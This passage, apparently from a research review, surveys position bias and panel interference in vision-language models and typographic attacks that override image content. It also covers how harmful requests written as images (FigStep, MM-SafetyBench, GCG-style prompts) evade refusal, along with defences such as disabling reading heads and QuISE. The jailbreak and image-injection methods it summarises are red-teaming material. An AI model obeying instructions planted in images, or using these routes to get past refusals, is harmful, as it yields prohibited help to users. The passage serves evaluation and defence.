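Zhu and colleagues argue, by ruling out other explanations, that the problem arises in the language model. They first covered small regions of the grid one at a time and recorded how much the model's output changed. Covering the matching picture changed the output most, wherever the picture was, so the models were evidently finding it. They then pasted 1,000 pictures onto a white background in each of the nine positions and compared the encoder's output with the caption. The similarity hardly varied with position.

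Zhu and colleagues concluded that this pattern in accuracy comes from a mismatch between the encoder's two-way attention and the language model's causal attention. Another possible cause was the language model's position encoding, which can weaken attention between distant tokens. But accuracy didn't track distance from the question, and changing the image's resolution, and with it the number of tokens, left the pattern largely the same.

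The encoder test shows a picture alone on a white background, so it can't detect whether the encoder mixes up adjacent pictures, as it might in the real grids.

In four of the five smaller models, the top row had the highest average accuracy, and only Qwen2.5-VL-7B did better further down. This also doesn't fit the simplest version of the theory, in which the top row should do worst because it comes first in the token sequence and has the least context under causal attention. Causal attention might still contribute in the opposite way, if pictures near the top benefit from having fewer earlier neighbours to interfere with them.

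Wu, Kim and Akata (2026) tested causal attention more directly in *From Drop-off to Recovery*. They trained pairs of models following the LLaVA-1.5 recipe, one with causal attention and one in which visual tokens could attend to each other in both directions. They then used a probe to identify what each patch showed, such as a wall or a bed. Two-way attention raised the probe's accuracy by 14.35 percentage points for the first patch, but the gain shrank over the following patches.

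These models cut an image into 24 by 24 patches. Each cell of a three-by-three grid would cover 64 of them, so a few weak patches in one corner can explain little of the difference between whole cells. In the model that used CLIP as its encoder, scores on ordinary questions barely changed. GQA went from 62.6 to 62.7, and TextVQA, a test of reading text in photographs, went from 46.9 to 47.0. With another encoder, SigLIP, TextVQA rose from 50.2 to 53.6, so the effect of causal attention may depend on the encoder. Wu and colleagues didn't test pictures in different cells of a grid.

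Other work is divided. *Rethinking Visual Information Processing in Multimodal LLMs* (2025) makes a similar argument to Zhu and colleagues and adopts two-way attention between visual tokens. *Rethinking Visual Token Reduction in LVLMs Under Cross-Modal Misalignment* (2025) lifted the causal restriction in trained LLaVA models when scoring which visual tokens to keep, and performance stayed the same or improved slightly. *Aligning What Vision-Language Models See and Perceive with Adaptive Information Flow* (2026) reports that letting visual tokens draw on later ones has a negative effect, probably because it disturbs how the model distributes its attention. Causal attention therefore plausibly contributes to position bias, but the evidence doesn't show that it is the main cause.

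### Adding global context to every token

The remedy that Zhu and colleagues propose, Adaptive Global Context Injection (AGCI), gives every visual token a summary of the whole image before the language model processes it. If the visual tokens are v₁, …, v_L, the summary is their average, g. The method measures how similar each token is to the average, wᵢ = cos(vᵢ, g), and replaces the token with

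vᵢ′ = vᵢ + λ(1 − wᵢ)g.

A token that points in the same direction as the average has wᵢ = 1 and doesn't change, while a token unrelated to the average has wᵢ = 0 and receives the full λg. λ is 0.3 for LLaVA-1.6 and 0.5 for the other models. Because g includes the bottom of the image, even the first token now carries some information about what comes later, without any change to causal attention.

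The researchers then fine-tuned each model on 10,000 examples so that it could adapt to the altered tokens.

| Model | Average accuracy | Gap between best and worst cell (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma3n-E4B | 89.3% → 97.1% | 4.9 → 1.5 |
| LLaVA-1.6-7B | 70.8% → 80.8% | 11.9 → 8.2 |
| InternVL3-8B | 84.0% → 85.5% | 5.2 → 5.0 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 72.5% → 78.4% | 8.3 → 5.7 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 82.5% → 89.6% | 4.2 → 3.1 |
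| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 82.0% → 83.1% | 1.6 → 1.8 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 70.1% → 86.1% | 3.2 → 1.1 |

(The paper prints an average of 87.44% for the modified Qwen3-VL-8B, but its nine positions average 78.44%.)

Accuracy rose in every model, and the gap between cells narrowed in all but one. The comparison models had no fine-tuning, so some of the gain might come from the extra training alone rather than from AGCI. That training might also have made the models answer yes more often, which would look like an improvement on this test.

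A fairer comparison comes from LLaVA-1.5, which the researchers trained from scratch with AGCI. It averaged 87.0% on POPE, which includes questions whose answer is no, compared with 81.4% for the standard model. However, POPE doesn't measure the effect of position. Results on other tests were mixed. Qwen2.5-VL-7B's score rose from 77.7 to 82.7 on TextVQA but fell from 71.1 to 69.4 on HallusionBench, a test of errors in reasoning about images.

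### How far a patch draws on distant patches

Attention locality, or how far across the image a patch can attend to other patches, determines whether one panel can affect another inside the encoder. In Qwen2.5-VL, 28 of the encoder's 32 layers limit attention to 112-pixel windows, while the other four let a patch attend to the whole image.

Two patches in distant panels can therefore exchange information directly only in those four layers. Patches on either side of a panel border can do so in every layer if they fall in the same window. In the 840-pixel grids of Zhu and colleagues, each cell is 280 pixels wide, or two and a half windows, so the border between the first and second columns runs through the middle of a window, while the one between the second and third falls between two windows.

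Cui, Yang and colleagues compared the contributions of windowed layers and layers with unrestricted attention by mirroring the position code in selected layers. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, nearly all of the effect on left–right answers came from the four layers with unrestricted attention, and most of that came from the last of the four. That layer's dominance was not predictable, but the small effect of the windowed layers was, since each window covers little of the overall layout.

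Tiling imposes a stricter limit because patches in different tiles can't exchange information in the encoder. By default, InternVL3 divides an image into up to 12 tiles, encodes each separately and adds a thumbnail of the whole picture, the only input in which the encoder processes the full layout. When Cui, Yang and colleagues split images into two side-by-side tiles and left out the thumbnail, InternVL3-2B's accuracy on left–right questions fell from 73.1% to 66.7%. Without the thumbnail, the language model had to infer the arrangement from the order of the tiles.

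These experiments measure where models get spatial relations from, not how much the content of one panel leaks into another. An experiment by Wu and colleagues comes closer to measuring leakage, though it concerns the language model and single scenes. In some photographs, the probe classified the model's tokens for patches of ceiling as sky. When the researchers stopped all visual tokens from drawing on these mistaken tokens, the errors cleared up in earlier layers. When they blocked the correctly identified ceiling tokens instead, more errors remained. Visual tokens can evidently correct or mislead one another, and a similar process could operate between panels.

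### Interference from neighbouring panels

The clearest evidence of such interference in models' final answers comes from *Muffin or Chihuahua?* (Fan, Gu and colleagues, 2024), which introduced MultipanelVQA, a benchmark of 6,600 questions about posters, web screenshots and artificial multi-panel images. The artificial images contained only pictures that every tested model could interpret when shown alone, so any error on the combined image had to come from the combination.

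GPT-4o, the best model at the time, answered 75.5% of the questions about artificial images correctly, compared with 96.0% for people. The model got 83.0% right when asked about the content of a particular panel, but only 49.0% when asked to choose which panel matched a description. All eight models became less accurate as the number of panels rose from two to eight.

Extra panels can make a model's answers worse by distracting it or by leaving fewer pixels for each picture. To separate these effects, Fan and colleagues first blanked out every panel except the one in question, keeping its size and position the same. All the models improved. The researchers then enlarged the picture and showed it alone, and all the models interpreted it correctly. For most models, removing the neighbours helped more than enlarging the picture, so distraction had done more damage than the loss of detail.

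Removing the neighbours also makes the task easier because the model no longer has to work out which panel the question refers to. GPT-4o's 49.0% suggests that locating panels was a large part of the difficulty. The experiment can't show how many errors came from mixing up the contents of two panels and how many came from looking at the wrong one.

Other layout features had less consistent effects. GPT-4o scored 76.2% with regular grids and 73.5% with irregular arrangements, and a chessboard background lowered its accuracy from 74.8% to 69.0%. Numbering the panels lowered its score on questions about one panel from 81.6% to 73.3%, but the score recovered to 79.0% when the question mentioned the panel's number. Gemini Pro Vision, by contrast, scored 3.3 points higher with numbers in both the image and the question than with none.

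GPT-5.2's perfect score on 12 by 12 colour grids suggests that current models may handle a few panels much better, although flat colours are far simpler than photographs. The newer open models in the probe by Zhu and colleagues still missed many matches in grids of nine pictures. Qwen3-VL-8B found 72.5% of the matches on average.

### A preference for the left

Position also affects what a model mentions first. Chaudhary, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Spatial Attention Bias in Vision-Language Models*, joined 50 pairs of object pictures side by side in both orders and asked models to describe each combined image. Qwen2.5-VL-7B described the left picture first in 97% of cases. So did AIN, a model fine-tuned on Arabic, which people read from right to left.

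Chaudhary and colleagues take the second result as evidence that the habit comes from the model's architecture rather than from reading direction. This evidence is fairly weak, because AIN was made by training an existing model on Arabic and may have kept that model's habit. The researchers also checked the instructions given to the people who described images for two training datasets and found no rule about starting on the left. But they didn't check the descriptions themselves, and people may start on the left without being told to.

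The 97% figure applies only to those two models. The researchers asked seven models, including Qwen2.5-VL-7B, for descriptions from left to right and from right to left, and compared the lengths. InternVL2-8B wrote 473 characters more on average when going from left to right, while GPT-5 Nano wrote only 3 more and Claude 4.5 Haiku 14 more. On pairs of dense screenshots, GPT-5 Nano instead wrote 180 characters more when going from right to left. Total length is a poor measure of spatial preference because it doesn't show which picture the extra words describe. More tellingly, Qwen2.5-VL-7B usually started on the left even when asked to describe screenshots from right to left.

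### What this means for safety

Like the tests of resizing and shifts, these experiments used harmless questions and don't measure refusal. A model might identify every panel correctly and still answer a harmful request.

The results suggest that testing one layout is not enough. Suppose a model misses a harmful picture 20% of the time in each cell of a three-by-three grid. If the misses are independent, an attacker who tries all nine cells will get about 87% of pictures (1 − 0.8⁹) past the model in at least one cell. If the model misses the same pictures in every cell, the figure stays at 20%. We can't tell which case applies from the averages that Zhu and colleagues report for each cell, because two cells can have the same accuracy while the model misses different pictures in each. A safety test would need to record whether each picture gets the same response in all nine cells.

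Tests of a remedy also have to include images that don't contain the target picture. If AGCI makes a model more likely to report a match, it could help the model detect a harmful picture in an awkward position, but it could also make the model mistake an innocent collage for a harmful one and refuse a harmless request.

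## How written words override what an image shows

Text in an image can override what the rest of the image shows, even when the text is plainly false. In 2021, Goh and colleagues found in *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* that a handwritten label could change CLIP's classification of an object. CLIP is the encoder in LLaVA and several other vision-language models, so researchers have since tested whether these models make the same mistake and which parts cause it.

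### Why words and objects compete

CLIP has an image encoder and a text encoder. Its developers trained them together on captioned images, so that an image's vector ends up close to its own caption's vector and far from those of other captions. To classify a photograph, software compares the photograph's vector with the vectors of several labels, such as "a photo of a clock" and "a photo of a taxi", and picks the closest.

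This training rewards any evidence that helps to match an image with its caption. If a photograph of a bakery has the word "bakery" over the door and in the caption, reading the sign works as well as recognising the bread. The encoder also has to fit everything into one vector. As a simplification, suppose that c and t are the vectors for "clock" and "taxi", both of length 1, and that a photograph of a clock beside a note reading "taxi" gets the vector

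v = ac + bt,

where a is the strength of the object and b the strength of the word. If the cosine similarity of c and t is ρ, then

v · t − v · c = (b − a)(1 − ρ).

Since ρ is less than 1, CLIP labels the image "taxi" whenever b is greater than a. The vector doesn't record that "taxi" came from a note and "clock" from an object. *QuISE* (Lu, Yin and Huang, 2026) cites 2022 work that traced the attack to this kind of entanglement between written and visual concepts.

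A vision-language model receives many visual tokens instead of one vector, so it could in principle represent the note and the clock separately and report both.

### Sticky notes beside ordinary objects

*SCAM* (Westerhoff, Purelku and colleagues, 2026) tested how often models confuse written words with what an image shows. Nine people with different phones took 1,162 photographs in homes, shops and streets. Each shows an object beside a sticky note with an unrelated English word handwritten on it. The set covers 660 kinds of object and 206 words or short phrases, including some that matter for driving, such as "pedestrian".

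The researchers made a clean version of each photograph by painting over the note in its own colour, and a third version by typing the same word onto the blank note. The object, the lighting and the note stay the same across versions, so any difference in accuracy must come from the word. Each vision-language model had to choose between two answers, the object and the word, so guessing would be correct half the time.

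| Model | Blank note | Handwritten word | Typed word |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-Llama3 8B | 98.1% | 39.5% | 44.0% |
| LLaVA-1.6 7B | 97.5% | 58.4% | 61.5% |
| LLaVA-1.6 13B | 98.9% | 58.0% | 55.4% |
| LLaVA-1.6 34B | 99.0% | 84.9% | 85.1% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 97.2% | 58.1% | 64.8% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 99.1% | 52.0% | 64.8% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 97.4% | 81.7% | 83.7% |
| Llama 3.2 Vision 90B | 98.9% | 71.0% | 74.7% |
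| Llama 4 Scout | 99.2% | 88.1% | 87.2% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 99.4% | 84.7% | 87.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 99.3% | 91.1% | 90.3% |
| GPT-4o | 99.5% | 96.8% | 94.6% |

The two-answer format makes the attack look stronger than it would be in ordinary use, because the wrong word is one of the two choices. A user who asked an open question might get a description of both the clock and the note.

Most earlier studies used typed words because they are much easier to produce. Westerhoff and colleagues conclude that typed words are a good substitute for handwriting. This seems right for vision-language models, because on average 96 photographs fooled a model only when the word was typed and 124 only when it was handwritten. But typed words exaggerate the problem for image encoders tested on their own, lowering the average accuracy of 99 encoders by 36 percentage points, compared with 26 for handwriting.

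### What makes a model easier to fool

The LLaVA models in the table all use the same OpenAI CLIP encoder. Tested separately, the encoder is one of the weakest, and its accuracy falls from 99.2% with a blank note to 33.9% with a handwritten word. Every LLaVA model did better than that, so their visual tokens must retain some evidence about the object that CLIP's single vector loses.

An encoder's training data strongly affects how easily written words mislead it. Westerhoff and colleagues compared encoders with the same architecture, ViT-B-16, trained on different collections of web images. On images with handwritten words, an encoder trained on an unfiltered collection called CommonPool was 88.7% accurate. Accuracy was 71.2% for an encoder trained only on the CommonPool images that an existing CLIP model had rated as similar to their captions. CLIP probably gives high ratings to images that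 contain the words of their captions, so the filter would select examples that teach an encoder to rely on writing. However, an encoder that reads badly is also hard to fool, so a high score doesn't necessarily mean better training.

Patch width seems to matter too. Among encoders trained on the same data, the one with 32-pixel patches scored 74.7%, one with 16-pixel patches scored 69.2%, and three of the four with 14-pixel patches scored between 61.9% and 63.0%. Smaller patches may make letters easier to read. But the encoders also differ in size, and the largest of the four with 14-pixel patches scored 70.9%.

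Larger language models generally did better. The 13B and 34B versions of LLaVA-1.6 use the same encoder, so the rise from 58.0% for the 13B to 84.9% for the 34B must come from the rest of the model. However, Gemma 3 12B did worse than the 4B version, and Llama 3.2 Vision 90B did worse than LLaVA-1.6 34B.

Westerhoff and colleagues replaced the encoder in LLaVA with a more robust one, keeping the language model and the training the same. They found no clear gain in robustness, which suggests that the encoder is not the main cause. Overall performance also fell.

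The newest model in the SCAM tests is Claude Sonnet 4, from May 2025. Lu and colleagues ran the same photographs on GPT-4.1-mini, which chose the object 99.1% of the time when the words were handwritten, and on InternVL3.5-8B, which did so 78.7% of the time. GPT-4.1-mini does not resist all typographic attacks this well. On a harder set called SELF, for which a vision-language model picked misleading text to suit each image, it answered only 54.8% of questions correctly, and InternVL3.5-8B only 4.5%. A random word on a sticky note is a fairly weak attack because it usually has nothing to do with the scene.

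### Size, opacity and position

The average accuracy of the encoders in SCAM fell as the sticky note got larger. Cheng, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Typographic Visual Prompts Injection Threats in Cross-Modality Generation Models*, varied the appearance of the text more systematically. Their Typographic Visual Prompt Injection dataset uses instructions instead of labels. They overlaid 2,000 images with a sentence telling the model to answer a question about the image with a particular word, here "sorry". An attack succeeded only if the model's whole response was that word.

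| Model | Smallest → largest text | Faintest → fully opaque text | Range across four positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 52.3% → 90.5% | 49.0% → 90.3% | 82.3–90.7% |
| LLaVA-1.6-72B | 2.0% → 68.8% | 24.7% → 68.8% | 35.0–68.8% |
| InternVL2.5-38B | 3.0% → 25.8% | 5.1% → 25.1% | 6.5–26.6% |
| Ovis2-34B | 0.3% → 14.3% | 4.2% → 14.3% | 14.3–38.4% |

Larger and more opaque text generally worked better, although the second-largest size worked best on InternVL2.5-38B. The text position that worked best on LLaVA-1.6-72B worked worst on Ovis2-34B, so a test that always puts text in the same place could rank the two models wrongly.

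Larger models were generally more likely to obey the sentence, the opposite of the size effect in SCAM. The 7B, 13B and 34B versions of LLaVA-1.6 never obeyed it, and Qwen2.5-VL-7B did so less than 1% of the time. The smaller models could generally transcribe the sentence when asked, so inability to read it doesn't explain their resistance. A more likely reason is that larger models are better at weighing a word against the object, which helps them resist misleading labels, but are also usually better at following commands, which makes them more likely to obey an instruction in a picture. The pattern has exceptions here too, since InternVL2.5-78B obeyed much less often than the 38B version.

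Cheng and colleagues also tried the target word without the rest of the sentence and found that it had little effect. This doesn't contradict SCAM, because the word there was one of the two permitted answers, while "sorry" isn't a plausible answer to a question about the colour of a car.

The success rate also depended on the target word. When the image contained an instruction to answer "unknown", GPT-4o did so in 76.5% of cases, but when the instruction was to answer "murder", it did so in only 15.0%. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the figures were 58.0% and 48.0%.

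### Two texts in the same place

One text can also override another. İncidelen, Kashkash and colleagues (2026), in *Sorry Robot, Happy Human*, made 300 images in which two phrases occupy the same space. At each position, thin sharp lines draw one letter and soft shading forms another. In one image the outlines read "SORRY ROBOT" and the shading reads "HAPPY HUMAN". The researchers asked ten people and six models to transcribe the text at two image sizes.

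| Reader | Outlines, 512 pixels | Shading, 512 pixels | Outlines, 64 pixels | Shading, 64 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 99.7% | 96.3% | 0% | 98.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 97.7% | 0% | 0% | 95.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 80.3% | 0% | 0% | 98.0% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 96.3% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 93.0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 98.7% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 96.3% | 0% | 0% | 93.7% |

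The models read the shaded letters almost perfectly once shrinking the image had removed the outlines, so the outlines seem to be what stops them from reading the shading at the larger size. Telling the models that there were two phrases, and how to separate them, hardly helped, and no model then got more than 1% of the shaded phrases fully right. The Gemini models returned nearly two phrases per image, but the second was usually made up, sometimes around a few correct letters.

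İncidelen and colleagues used only one style of lettering and didn't show the shaded layer alone at full size, so it's unclear how much of the failure comes from competition between the layers. Participants could also view the images from any distance, which helps people separate sharp detail from soft shading. The results show that a person and a current model can get different messages from the same legible picture, though these images weren't attacks.

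### The parts of a model that read

If only a few parts of a model read text, developers could switch those parts off to stop words from overriding objects. Researchers have found such parts in both the language model and the encoder.

In the language model, Baek and colleagues call them OCR heads, after optical character recognition. To find these attention heads, they turned pages of text into images, hid a number or a sentence in them and asked the model to repeat it. For each word or digit of the answer, they checked which part of the input each head attended to most. A head's score is

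(answer tokens for which the head focused on the right patches) ÷ (all answer tokens).

An attention head counted as an OCR head if its score averaged above 0.1 over 1,200 tests and exceeded 0.1 in at least a tenth of them. These heads respond to the shapes of letters. In Qwen2-VL-7B, four of the five heads most involved in reading "1" were also among the top five for "i".

Switching off the 20 strongest OCR heads lowered Qwen2-VL-7B's score on multi-page documents from 69.1 to 47.7, a larger drop than on single documents. Its score on typed questions from the Natural Questions dataset barely changed, from 58.0 to 56.8. Baek and colleagues didn't test images with misleading words, so we don't know whether switching off these heads would prevent a typographic attack.

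*Dyslexify* (Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues, 2025) looked for similar heads in CLIP's image encoder and tested them against attacks. CLIP collects information about the whole image in an extra vector called the class token, which it then compares with the labels. Probes trained on this token after every layer showed that information about the object built up gradually, while information about a word pasted onto the image appeared suddenly in the second half of the encoder.

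To find the heads responsible, they added text to the bottom of 10,000 photographs and scored each head by the share of its attention to patches that went to patches with text. Starting with the highest-scoring head, they switched off each one if doing so improved accuracy on images with misleading words. A switched-off head no longer adds anything to the class token. They stopped when accuracy on ordinary images had fallen by one percentage point, or when ten heads in a row had brought no improvement. They switched off 8 of 144 heads in the smallest encoder and 26 of 576 in the largest.

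| Encoder | Images with a misleading word | Ordinary images | Reading single words |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | 46.9% → 66.8% | 74.4% → 75.0% | 55.5% → 25.0% |
| ViT-L | 51.9% → 72.2% | 79.8% → 79.5% | 65.8% → 35.5% |
| ViT-H | 54.1% → 75.3% | 83.7% → 83.4% | 63.5% → 51.3% |
| ViT-g | 46.7% → 68.8% | 83.2% → 82.6% | 65.1% → 51.4% |
| ViT-bigG | 61.9% → 78.6% | 85.1% → 84.7% | 74.8% → 54.5% |

The first two columns are for ImageNet-100, a set of photographs in 100 categories. Switching off the heads recovered most of the lost accuracy and barely harmed ordinary classification, but the encoders became much worse at reading. Hufe and colleagues also varied how much the heads attended to the patches, without switching them off. The more the heads attended to the patches, the more likely the wrong word became, which is good evidence that these heads carry the word into the class token.

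This method needs labelled images and many rounds of testing. Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Robustness against Typographic Attack with Training-free Concept Localization*, found heads without labels by also considering what information each head moves. Suppose that a head gives patch j a share Aⱼ of its attention, and that the patch contains an amount Vⱼ of some concept. The head then passes on

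F = Σ AⱼVⱼ.

If sⱼ is the raw score that determines how much attention patch j receives, the effect of raising it slightly is

∂F/∂sⱼ = Aⱼ(Vⱼ − F).

A patch therefore counts as important if the head already attends to it and it contains more of the concept than the head's weighted average. Nobody knows in advance which direction in a head's output represents writing, so Liu and colleagues tried many random directions. For each direction, they compared the importance of patches with and without text. They then switched off heads that scored more than one standard deviation above their layer's average. The search used 1,280 images and took under a minute for each encoder.

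On images with realistic added text, such as neon signs and speech balloons, the average accuracy of five CLIP encoders rose from 57.7% to 77.0%. Dyslexify reached 72.8% when Liu and colleagues ran it with the same small amount of data. Accuracy on ordinary images fell from 81.5% to 81.0%. Liu and colleagues didn't test how well the altered encoders could still read.

They also applied the method to the encoders of newer vision-language models. They tested these on RIO-Bench, a set of questions about images with misleading text, using the part in which the model should ignore the writing. The gains were much smaller:

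| Model | Accuracy without → with the change |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 70.1% → 71.7% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 48.2% → 49.8% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 58.2% → 58.5% |
| InternVL3.5-14B | 53.1% → 53.1% |

The largest gain among the seven models Liu and colleagues tested was 1.7 points, though they call the gains substantial. The gains are probably small because CLIP uses only the class token, a single summary vector, while these language models receive a token for every part of the image. Keeping a word out of the class token doesn't remove it from the tokens that cover the word, and the language model has its own OCR heads to decode those. Hufe and colleagues had warned that Dyslexify might help models like LLaVA less for the same reason.

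### How a remedy decides that text is irrelevant

A developer who switches off the reading heads assumes in advance that writing will never matter in any image. This can be reasonable for a narrow task. Hufe and colleagues tested a CLIP model for diagnosing skin cancer. Its accuracy fell from 84.1% to 62.1% when the image contained a misleading word, and switching off the reading heads raised it to 81.4%. But even in medicine the assumption doesn't always hold, since X-rays often have an "R" to mark the patient's right side.

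Blurring relies on the same assumption but changes the image instead of the model. Hufe and colleagues ran a text detector on each image and blurred any text it found. This worked better than Dyslexify on all five encoders, with 79.6% against 68.8% on ViT-g, and changed accuracy on ordinary images by no more than 0.3 points. It requires an extra step for every image and fails if the detector misses the text.

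A user can also tell the model to ignore text in the image. In the tests by Cheng and colleagues, this lowered attack success from 60.0% to 12.0% for GPT-4o but only from 66.5% to 50.0% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. But the user has to know beforehand that the task won't require any text in the image.

QuISE, the method Lu and colleagues propose, makes the decision separately for each question. It works on closed models because it changes only the image. First, the model lists the text it finds in the image and picks out any that might influence its answer, while a text detector locates that text. The software then makes two copies of the image and replaces the selected text in each with a different word unrelated to the question or the scene. If the model gives the same answer for both copies, QuISE uses that answer. Otherwise it keeps the model's answer for the original image.

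A preliminary test on 600 attacked images supports replacing words instead of blurring them slightly. Changes that left the text legible, such as a different font, lower contrast or mild blur, raised accuracy only from 57.1% to 64.6%. Changing or removing the text's meaning raised it to 86.6%, close to the 88.9% on clean images.

Across SCAM, SELF and a third set with text designed to fit the scene, QuISE raised accuracy considerably:

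| Model | Attacked | With QuISE | Attack-caused errors corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 46.8% | 78.0% | 73.9% |
| LLaVA-OneVision-8B | 43.8% | 73.3% | 75.0% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 33.2% | 63.4% | 70.3% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 72.7% | 85.8% | 67.9% |

Lu and colleagues also report that QuISE made only 0.5% to 1.1% of previously correct answers wrong on attacked images, where the added text is never needed. But on clean images whose text the model had to read, QuISE reduced Qwen2.5-VL-7B's score to 80.5% of its original value.

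The second copy prevents a larger loss. If someone asks for the name on a shop sign, the answers differ because each copy contains a different word, so the model falls back on the real sign. With only one edited copy, Qwen2.5-VL-7B kept just 40.5% of its score. But the check fails when the model can guess without the text. If a sign on a brightly lit shop reads "closed" and a user asks whether the shop is open, the model may answer "yes" to both edited copies, and QuISE will discard a correct "no". QuISE can also fail to correct an attack, because it keeps the answer to the attacked image if the detector misses the misleading word or the two answers differ.

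QuISE's underlying problem is that it looks for text that could influence the answer, whether that text is useful or misleading. A jar of white crystals labelled "salt" might contain sugar, but the label is usually the best evidence available. Neither the question nor the picture shows whether the label is correct.

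## Whether a request written as an image escapes refusal

A model may correctly read a harmful request written in an image and still not refuse it as it would if the user had typed it. In 2023, two studies found that open models complied much more often when the harmful words were in the image than when they were typed. Tests on newer models have found smaller differences, and some of these models comply more often with typed requests.

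### The first results

In *FigStep*, Gong, Ran and colleagues (2023) put 500 harmful questions to six open models. An attack counted as successful if human judges found prohibited help in any of five attempts.

| Model | Typed question | FigStep |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 7B | 57.4% | 84.0% |
| LLaVA-1.5 13B | 45.4% | 88.2% |
| MiniGPT4 (Llama 2 7B) | 23.8% | 82.6% |
| MiniGPT4 (Vicuna 7B) | 50.6% | 68.0% |
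| MiniGPT4 (Vicuna 13B) | 83.4% | 85.2% |
| CogVLM 1.1 | 8.2% | 87.0% |
| Average | 44.8% | 82.5% |

CogVLM's rate for typed questions is low because the model often misunderstood questions that came without an image and replied that the image didn't contain the answer, rather than carefully refusing.

FigStep does more than turn a question into a picture. It also rewords the request and adds a typed instruction that looks harmless. Gong and colleagues tested these parts separately on 50 questions:

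| Version | LLaVA-1.5 13B | MiniGPT4 (Llama 2 7B) | CogVLM 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question typed | 32% | 18% | 10% |
| Same question in an image | 0% | 26% | 4% |
| FigStep's wording, all typed | 60% | 30% | 0% |
| FigStep | 92% | 90% | 82% |

Putting the question in an image without FigStep's other changes made the attack less successful on two of the three models. But the full FigStep attack did much better than the same wording typed as text, so the image helped when combined with the other changes.

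The effect was smaller on closed models. Success rose from 18% to 34% on GPT-4V and from 28% to 48% on GPT-4o. A variant that spread the harmful phrase over several images reached 70% and 62%, respectively.

In *MM-SafetyBench*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2023) moved only the key phrase of each question into the image. The rest of the question remained typed and referred to the phrase without repeating it. Across 13 topics, the average attack success rate on LLaVA-1.5-7B rose from 41.0% to 71.5%.

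That average understates the change for plainly harmful requests. Five of the topics cover politics and legal, financial or medical advice, where typed questions already succeeded 79% to 95% of the time. Across the other eight topics, the average success rate rose from 11% to 55%.

When the image showed a generated picture of the thing instead of its name, the overall average was only 45.4%. The model may not have recognised what some of the pictures were meant to show. Liu and colleagues warn that some models in their tests looked safe only because they misread the image or didn't understand the question.

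### Typed and pictured prompts compared

Neither study mainly compared identical requests as text and as images. *Reading Between the Pixels*, by Cisco researchers Balakrishnan, Mendapara and Garg (2026), made that comparison on newer models. The researchers took 1,000 prompts from SALAD-Bench, a public dataset that combines harmful requests with jailbreak techniques. They sent each prompt as typed text and as black writing on a white image, in twelve font sizes from 6 to 28 pixels. A short, neutral typed instruction accompanied each image.

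GPT-4o judged the responses and counted any information useful for the harmful purpose as a success, even if the response also contained warnings. The table shows attack success rates for six of the sizes and for typed text:

| Form of the prompt | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Mistral Large 3 | Qwen3-VL-4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 pixels | 0.3% | 1.2% | 15.0% | 23.9% |
| 8 pixels | 3.5% | 10.5% | 67.9% | 40.8% |
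| 10 pixels | 6.4% | 21.6% | 73.5% | 43.1% |
| 12 pixels | 7.0% | 18.8% | 75.5% | 42.7% |
| 20 pixels | 7.7% | 16.4% | 73.8% | 48.2% |
| 28 pixels | 5.7% | 18.0% | 74.5% | 46.0% |
| Typed | 35.6% | 46.6% | 85.0% | 48.9% |

Attack success levelled off at about 10 to 12 pixels, probably because the models could read the writing at that size. Typed text worked far better than any image on GPT-4o and Claude, the reverse of the 2023 results.

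Balakrishnan and colleagues describe typed text and images as comparable on Mistral and Qwen3-VL. This fits Qwen3-VL better than Mistral, where typed text succeeded 9.5 percentage points more often than the best image. The paper gives Qwen3-VL's success rate at 20 pixels as 48.2% in one place and 43.4% in another, so small differences mean little here.

Zhang and colleagues found that attaching even a blank image makes some models refuse more, so some of the gap in refusal rates may have nothing to do with the writing in the image.

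### Prompts designed to work as text

The choice of prompts may also have favoured typed text, most clearly in the 229 prompts produced by a method called GCG. GCG uses an automated search to find a string of text tokens that pushes a model towards complying, then adds that string to the request. A picture of the string contains the same characters but reaches the model as visual tokens, so the string may no longer work.

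The paper breaks down its results for 20-pixel writing by attack type, so these prompts can be left out. Each cell gives success for typed text, then for images, and the last row is an average weighted by the number of prompts.

| Attack type | Prompts | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Mistral Large 3 | Qwen3-VL-4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 229 | 76.4% → 4.9% | 59.4% → 11.4% | 95.6% → 74.7% | 71.6% → 72.9% |
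| TAP | 125 | 71.2% → 38.4% | 51.2% → 19.2% | 84.0% → 80.0% | 58.4% → 56.8% |
| GPTFuzz | 62 | 50.0% → 0.0% | 24.2% → 12.9% | 67.7% → 58.1% | 33.9% → 38.7% |
| Other jailbreak prompts | 582 | 10.1% → 2.2% | 42.8% → 21.0% | 82.8% → 73.7% | 39.3% → 37.5% |
| All except GCG | 769 | 23.2% → 7.9% | 42.7% → 20.1% | 81.8% → 73.5% | 42.0% → 40.7% |

Excluding GCG shrinks the gap from about 28 points to 15 for GPT-4o, but only to 23 for Claude. Qwen3-VL complied with GCG prompts as often in images as in text, perhaps because it would have complied with many of the requests even without the added string.

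The remaining prompts may favour typed text too, because TAP and GPTFuzz also search automatically for wording that gets past a model's refusals, though they produce ordinary sentences. The study didn't test plain harmful requests, so it can't show whether GPT-4o and Claude also refuse those more often as images than as typed text.

In *MMJailBench*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared typed instructions with instructions written in an image on 16 models, including GPT-5. They combined 272 harmful aims with six ways of framing the request and five kinds of accompanying picture, and tested each combination both ways. Both versions included a picture, so the presence of an image can't explain a difference between them. Writing the instruction in an image did not consistently make attacks more successful, and the framing mattered much more.

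Wang and colleagues also calculated a success rate that leaves out misunderstood requests:

successful attacks ÷ (all attempts − misunderstood attempts).

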